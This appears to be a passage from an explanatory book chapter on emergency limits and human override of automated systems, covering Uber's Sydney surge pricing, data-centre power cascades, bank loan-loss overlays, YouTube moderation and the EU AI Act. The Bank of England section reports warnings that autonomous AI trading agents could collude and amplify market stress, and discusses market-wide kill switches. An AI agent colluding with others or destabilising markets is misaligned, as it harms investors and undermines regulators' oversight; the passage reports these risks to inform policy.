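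### Emergency caps on ride prices

A price cap limits an automated system without stopping it. Ride-hailing firms such as Uber use software that raises fares when requests outnumber drivers. Higher fares discourage some passengers and attract drivers, so this is normally a damping loop.

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people hurried to leave the area, Uber's software detected only a surge in requests, like one after a concert, and raised fares there to about four times the normal level, according to press reports. Uber's local staff at first defended the increase as a way to bring in more drivers. After public anger, they made rides out of the centre free and promised refunds. The company later apologised for not stopping the higher fares immediately.

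Uber already had an emergency cap in the United States. In July 2014 it had agreed with New York's attorney general to limit fares in emergencies. The cap was the highest fare multiple from the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest-priced days. If the four highest daily peaks were 3.5, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.2 times the normal fare, the cap would be 2.2. Sydney had no such rule, so the response depended on how soon staff understood what was happening and what they decided.

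An automatic trigger could limit fares during that delay. For example, if requests in a small area jumped without a known cause, the software could cap fares at twice the normal level until an employee had checked the news. After an unlisted concert, passengers might then wait longer for a car because fewer drivers would come. That longer wait corresponds to the 4 in the switching example, and it is a small harm compared with charging people four times the normal fare to escape a siege.

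The cap can leave the incentive for drivers in place. While rides out of central Sydney were free, Uber kept paying drivers the higher rate, which weakened the harmful effect of the pricing loop but still encouraged drivers to work.

### When every fallback has the same trigger

When the voltage from the grid drops, a data centre's batteries take over almost instantly, and its generators start if the problem lasts. In July 2024 these fallbacks worked at many data centres at the same moment, which created a problem for the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American power grids, describes the event in its *Incident Review* but doesn't name the place. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, says it happened in the area served by the utility Dominion.

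At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lowered the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for about a twentieth of a second.

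Many data centres count voltage dips and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute. They stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres whose own equipment had disconnected them.

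Power stations were now producing more than customers used, so frequency and voltage rose. NERC found that neither reached a dangerous level, though operators had to lower the voltage. It also noted that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of this much demand.

Each data centre kept running, and no single one had done anything wrong. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames designs that companies copied from site to site. He also points out that nobody had coordinated the counting rule with the grid's practice of reconnecting lines several times.

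A similar but larger event occurred on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, a broken line led data centres with 2,970 megawatts of demand to switch to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which led others to switch and removed another 1,099 megawatts. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest it has experienced.

If high voltage alone caused the second wave, the loop gain was 1,099 / 2,970 = 0.37. At that gain, further waves would have taken the total to about 4,700 megawatts, but equipment and operators brought the voltage down first. It is not certain that high voltage was the only cause. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the same explanation as PJM, but Dominion's timeline in the same slides puts the second wave 10 to 15 seconds after the last attempts to reconnect the broken line. Those attempts may have set off some of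 the switching directly. Dominion describes its findings as preliminary.

### Varied triggers and a staged return

The timing of the 2024 dips shows how varying the triggers could have changed the outcome. Suppose the 1,260 megawatts had been divided equally among sites that switch after three, four and five dips within a minute.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Dips in the past minute | Demand that switches |
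|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 | 420 MW |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 | 420 MW |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 | 0 |

The largest single drop would have been a third of its actual size, and 420 megawatts would have stayed on the grid throughout. Raising every site's trigger to five dips in a minute would have prevented all the counted switching that evening. But a fault that reached five would then have removed all 1,260 megawatts at once, so a higher common trigger makes large drops less frequent but doesn't reduce their size.

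Variation also weakens the voltage loop. Suppose M megawatts of data centres switch at voltages spread evenly over a range of width W, and each megawatt that leaves raises the voltage by v. A rise of one unit then makes M/W megawatts leave, which raises the voltage by a further

κ = vM / W.

In an example with 3,000 megawatts of data centres, each 1,000 megawatts that leave the grid raise the voltage by 1% of its normal level. If the sites' voltage triggers all lie within two percentage points of each other, κ is 1.5, and the switching spreads until every site has left. If the triggers are spread over six points, κ is 0.5. Varying the agents' settings also helped in Kohli's simulated market, where it reduced market-wide selling more than any other single change.

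Sites with later triggers bear the cost because they have to withstand more dips or higher voltages. If each extra dip carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outage costing $5 million, a site that waited for two more dips would lose $1,000 per event on average. That may be a small cost for the region, but the site's owner bears the whole risk and receives little of the benefit, so owners are unlikely to volunteer for later triggers. Power Magazine lists other burdens, including new recording equipment, tests on running computers and changes that take years, and Savalia concedes that some existing sites cannot ride through these disturbances.

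The load also needs to return to the grid in stages. If all 1,260 megawatts came back within a minute, the grid would have to find the output of a large power station in that time. At 50 megawatts a minute, the return takes about 25 minutes. Each megawatt spends an average of 12.6 extra minutes on backup power, for a total of roughly 265 megawatt-hours. If backup power costs $300 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the delay costs about $80,000 across the region. NERC advises grid operators to include limits on reconnection speed in their agreements with large customers.

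In Texas, rules on how data centres must ride through grid disturbances took effect on 1 August 2026. No national standard applies to data centres yet. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards by the end of the year, but PJM reports that this set will not include minimum ride-through requirements, which should follow in 2027.

### The Bank of England and AI trading

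British rules, which date from EU membership, already require trading venues to be able to halt trading after large price moves. Firms that trade by algorithm must each have a kill switch that can cancel all their open orders at once. The Bank of England is now studying whether markets need a common kill switch for AI.

On 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she asked whether markets need guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers (2026) reported that such switches were under consideration, but Breeden only suggested that the Bank's research could explore them, and she gave no trigger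 level, design or date.

In that research, called Project Logos, the Bank of England works with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. They simulate a market of agents built on language models to find out which design features lead to herding. Breeden said the work could also examine whether the agents' goals could include public policy aims. The simulations partly address a complaint by Parliament's Treasury Committee that the authorities were waiting to see what AI would do. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this charge in April, citing its scenario analysis and simulations.

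In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed two ways firms' AI models could threaten financial stability. Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reports that Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, though herding was a possible one. He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech titled *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, *Speeches*). According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, he said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported a similar warning from the whole committee.

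All these warnings concern what agents could do. Breeden said trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 80% of 105 firms had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The FCA is not yet asking for new powers over AI, but it has said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to serious AI failures and near-misses.

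| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| American market-wide halts and price limits | In force |
| British kill switches for single trading firms | In force |
| Texas ride-through rules for data centres | In force since August 2026 |
| First national American standards for data centres | Ordered, due by the end of 2026 |
| National minimum ride-through requirements | In draft, expected in 2027 |
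| Incident reports on AI failures to the FCA | Announced |
| British market-wide kill switch for AI trading | Under study |
| Public policy aims in trading agents' goals | Under study |

A kill switch that stops only AI agents could make a crash worse, because agents may be buyers as well as sellers. If they account for a share s of the forced selling and a share d of the market's depth, stopping them changes the loop gain from κ to

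κ × (1 − s) / (1 − d).

Suppose κ is 0.5. If agents do 40% of the forced selling and provide 20% of the depth, the switch lowers κ to 0.38. If they do 20% of the selling and provide 40% of the depth, it raises κ to 0.67, and a 2% shock grows to 6% instead of 4%. The switch helps only if the agents' share of forced selling is larger than their share of depth. A regulator would need to know both shares under stress, when some agents may already have stopped buying. Halting all trading avoids this problem, but it also stops people who would have bought.

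## Human override

Human override is a person's power to correct, suspend or replace an automated decision during a crisis, whereas circuit breakers and fallback rules carry out choices people made beforehand. People may know things the software has no record of, such as a lockdown the government announced an hour ago.

Staff at the bank whose fraud detector started flagging honest customers could override it in three ways. An investigator could look at one blocked payment and release it. A manager could lower the fraud score of every first order from an online supermarket. Or the bank could switch off automatic blocking and rely on customers to report fraud.

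| Power | Time | Information the model lacks | Authority | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one decision | Minutes per case | Facts about that case | Permission to disagree with the model | More for every extra case |
| Adjust a whole group | Days or weeks | How the group has changed | Control over the model's output | A few specialists |
| Switch the system off | Seconds, if people have agreed on it beforehand | Whether the fallback would do better | Control over the whole service | Few for the switch, perhaps many for the fallback |

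### The staffing limit

Twenty reviewers who each handle 50 cases a day clear 1,000 a day in total. If 5,000 new cases arrive every day, the backlog grows by 4,000 a day and reaches 120,000 after a month.

The reviewers could instead try to keep pace. A reviewer who decides 50 cases in an eight-hour day has almost ten minutes for each. To get through all 5,000, each reviewer would have to decide 250 a day, with less than two minutes per case. Many would probably confirm whatever the software recommended, and the bank would be paying for reviews that didn't change those decisions.

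The bank could also send only a fifth of the cases to reviewers, choosing those where a mistake would harm the customer most. Choosing the cases where the model is least certain could miss errors, because after a concept shift the model's certainty is also based on outdated patterns, and it may be confidently wrong.

Adjusting a whole group takes no more staff for 5,000 cases than for 50. The drawback is that a mistaken adjustment affects all 5,000.

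### Screeners who disagreed with a faulty score

A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people notice a model's errors on the job. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from government records. If a child's score for the risk of having to leave home was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

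The fault fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each worker saw with the one the model should have produced. Workers chose to investigate 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but 57% of those given it wrongly. The 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases, so the rate for correctly labelled ones must be higher.

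Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported their judgement, as social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They also investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases, but not all of those decisions were mistakes, because a caller can report something serious that no score includes.

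De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they could still open the records behind the score, had time to read them, and had learned the job before the score existed. The study was retrospective, so it can't show how much each factor mattered.

A sudden change in behaviour could make it harder for staff to recognise and override a wrong score. Staff in Allegheny County could find the correct facts on another screen, but after a concept shift even accurate records can mislead. A surge of cases also leaves less time to review each one. Experience from before the change is less useful, and staff who have always worked with a score may have little practice deciding without one.

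### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation even when available information indicates that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or to miss a problem because no alarm went off. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that complex tasks and time pressure increase this reliance, and a crisis usually brings both. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore a model after they have seen it fail, and it could continue after the model becomes accurate again.

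A reviewer improves a model's yes-or-no decisions only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Let m be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review helps if mc is greater than (1 − m)w, which means

m > w / (c + w).

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a model's errors and reverses 5% of its correct decisions. Review then reduces total errors only if the model is wrong more than 7.7% of the time.

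| Situation | Model's error rate | Accuracy without review | Accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 2% | 98% | 94.3% |
| After a shift | 20% | 80% | 88% |
| After a shift, with a rushed reviewer who corrects only 20% of errors | 20% | 80% | 80% |

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

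Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people were right 55% of the time. Together they scored 69%, so people introduced more errors than they corrected. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

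This is mildly encouraging for override in a crisis, because a sudden shift can make a model less accurate than people. But the experiments compared different tasks rather than one task before and after a sudden change. The change could also make people less accurate, since a fraud investigator learned what fraud looks like from the same past payments as the detector. A bank also cannot count on better displays to help the investigator, because showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average.

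The experiments also predate current AI systems. If current systems are more accurate on ordinary days, routine review will do harm more often, which is a reason to give reviewers more power after an alarm than before one. Reviewers would still need regular practice to stay skilled enough to make useful corrections.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break the rules, and human reviewers check them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers find millions of flagged videos every quarter that break no rule. In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home. It let the software remove more videos by itself instead of removing only those the remaining reviewers had time to check. The company accepted lower accuracy as a result, especially for violent extremism and child safety, where removals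 more than tripled.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

These are YouTube's figures. The BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* reports the appeals, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reports the reinstatements. The number of first-quarter removals varies slightly between press reports, from 5.6 million in TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* to 6.1 million in Tubefilter (2020).

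Successful appeals amounted to 1.4% of removals in the second quarter, about twice the earlier share. The true error rate was probably higher, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. It was probably also well below the 50% error rate among appealed removals, since people whose videos broke no rule have more reason to appeal. Many uploaders may not have cared enough to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. The software did not cause all of the rise in removals, because people stuck at home were also making more videos.

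Reviewing only appealed removals saves staff time. If one reviewer handles 50 videos a day, checking every removal that quarter would have taken about 2,500 reviewers, while checking only the appeals would have taken about 72. But appeals correct mistakes only after the harm is done, and only for people who ask. YouTube put extra staff on appeals. It also did not issue strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident of a violation.

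With fewer reviewers, YouTube also had fewer new decisions on which to train its software, just as people's videos were changing. Facebook was short of moderators too, but there the shortage led to less enforcement rather than more, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*. By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back.

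### Banks' corrections to loan-loss models

After 2020, banks adjusted their models' output for whole groups of borrowers. IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, requires banks to set money aside for expected loan losses, which their models forecast from data such as unemployment and missed payments. During the pandemic, governments supported borrowers on a huge scale, so a slump no longer led to the usual number of defaults, a change known as concept shift.

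Saporta (2021), in *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting*, told British banks what their auditors had found. She was then in charge of prudential policy at the Bank of England's supervisory arm.

| | June 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of adjustments on modelled losses | −9% | +21% |
| Range across banks | From a cut of over 30% to an increase of 73% | From an increase of 7% to one of 78% |
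| Main reason | Models predicted too many defaults because they left out government support | Models predicted too few because support had kept missed payments low |

The average adjustment reversed direction within a year, so a bank that had permanently built its first correction into the model would have made the second error worse. Saporta also blames the design of the models, many of which could not distinguish vulnerable industries from others. The Bank of England reported in 2020 that several important models were already failing their checks before the pandemic, so the sudden change did not cause all of the problems.

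These adjustments could also affect lending. Money set aside for losses reduces a bank's capital, and a bank with less capital may lend less, which deepens the slump. If the banks were right in June 2020, their corrections kept some of the models' overestimate of losses out of this feedback loop. Saporta's letter does not estimate how much this affected lending.

Supervisors worried that the adjustments were arbitrary. If two banks' models had each predicted losses of £100 million in June 2020, the bank with the lowest adjustment would have set aside less than £70 million and the one with the highest £173 million. Some of this difference was surely justified, because the banks had different borrowers and models, but an outsider could not tell how much.

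For *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), the European Central Bank questioned 51 banks about their overlays, which are adjustments made after a model has run. Overlays accounted for about a quarter of the money set aside for loans whose borrowers were still paying, and this share showed no visible downward trend. Some banks had no sound method for setting overlays and relied too much on purely subjective estimates.

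Banks with higher profits also tended to make larger overlays, but the losses their models predicted showed no relation to profits. The ECB takes this as a sign that some banks use overlays to smooth their reported earnings, by setting more aside in good years. If profitable banks made larger overlays because their loans were riskier, their models would probably predict larger losses too. The ECB still prefers overlays to a statistical model without enough data on a new risk, and considers ignoring the risk the worst option.

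How a bank adjusts a model's predictions matters, as well as how much. Suppose a model predicts losses of £8 million on loans to office workers and £2 million on loans to restaurant workers, and a lockdown will raise the second figure to £7 million. Multiplying both figures by 1.5 gives the correct total of £15 million, but splits it into £12 million and £3 million. The bank has set aside enough money overall, but it still treats restaurant workers as much safer borrowers than they are. Bailey (2024), in *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL and climate risk*, criticises British banks for still scaling whole portfolios in this way.

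Specialists were scarce too. Some banks postponed independent checks of their models so staff could work out adjustments. Others delayed updating their models because pandemic data was distorted, which left them with models built on data several years old. Bailey expected banks to rely on adjustments for the foreseeable future. In September 2025 British supervisors again found that current risks differed from those the models were built to capture, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025).

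### Zillow stops buying houses

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold houses. Its profit depended on forecasting each house's sale price months ahead. House prices had risen steeply during the pandemic, and in 2021 the company bought houses at prices that soon looked too high.

In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so its inventory grew by more than 6,600. In October it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). On 2 November it announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff. The chief executive, Rich Barton, now gave a different main reason: "the unpredictability in forecasting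 home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

Switching off an automated system stops new decisions, but a firm still has to honour the contracts that the system has already led it to sign. Zillow Group (2021) cut the stated value of its houses by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each house bought in the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had agreed to buy but did not yet own.

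Some press accounts after the closure claimed that Zillow had limited its pricing staff's power to change the software's offers. If so, the company had people with the time and perhaps the knowledge to correct the prices, but not the authority. Zillow's disclosed losses can't confirm this, because they would look much the same if staff had been free to intervene and had priced homes as badly as the software did.

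### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, and stop the system with a button or a similar procedure. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

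These duties have not started yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

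The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring loan applicants and deciding who receives public benefits, so the article would cover a European version of some of California's screening. Fraud detection in finance is exempt from the credit-scoring entry, and most software for trading or ordering stock is not on the list. A program that only follows rules written by people, such as a simple volatility target, does not count as AI under the Act.

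Article 14 is also less useful in a surge than for a single bad decision. It provides for reversing one output and stopping the system, but does not mention adjusting the output for a whole group, which was the banks' main tool in 2020. The Act sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer, so a benefits agency could appoint 20 well-trained people with full authority and still fall 4,000 cases further behind every day.

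### Which cascades people can steer

When people have stepped in, they have usually taken weeks or months to do so. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first covid-19 patient. British banks had made large adjustments by June 2020, about three months after the first lockdown. California's unemployment agency took about four months to restore the identity alert it had removed.

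Human override is fast enough for lending, hospital alerts, benefit claims and most supply chains, where each feedback cycle takes days or longer. People can steer these cascades if they have the authority to act and can do more than review individual cases. A day-long bank run leaves time for perhaps one or two large decisions, such as an emergency loan, and only if officials have decided beforehand who may make them.

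People can do little about a flash crash, a wave of crypto liquidations or a mass switch of data centres to backup power except set limits beforehand. The same holds for AI agents that act many times a minute, and Breeden doubts that people could approve every action such agents take. People can still revise the limits between crises, as ProShares did when it reduced its funds' multiples after February 2018.

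A designer can sometimes delay only the unusual decisions. For example, the cap on the fifty shops' orders could hold any order above twice the normal amount for an employee to review in the morning, instead of refusing it. One reviewer could check fifty held orders in a day and would only need to have read the news to judge them.

Waiting for human approval does a shop little harm, because the delivery lorry doesn't leave until morning. A fund that waits for approval while others sell gets a worse price, so no fund has much reason to adopt such a delay alone.
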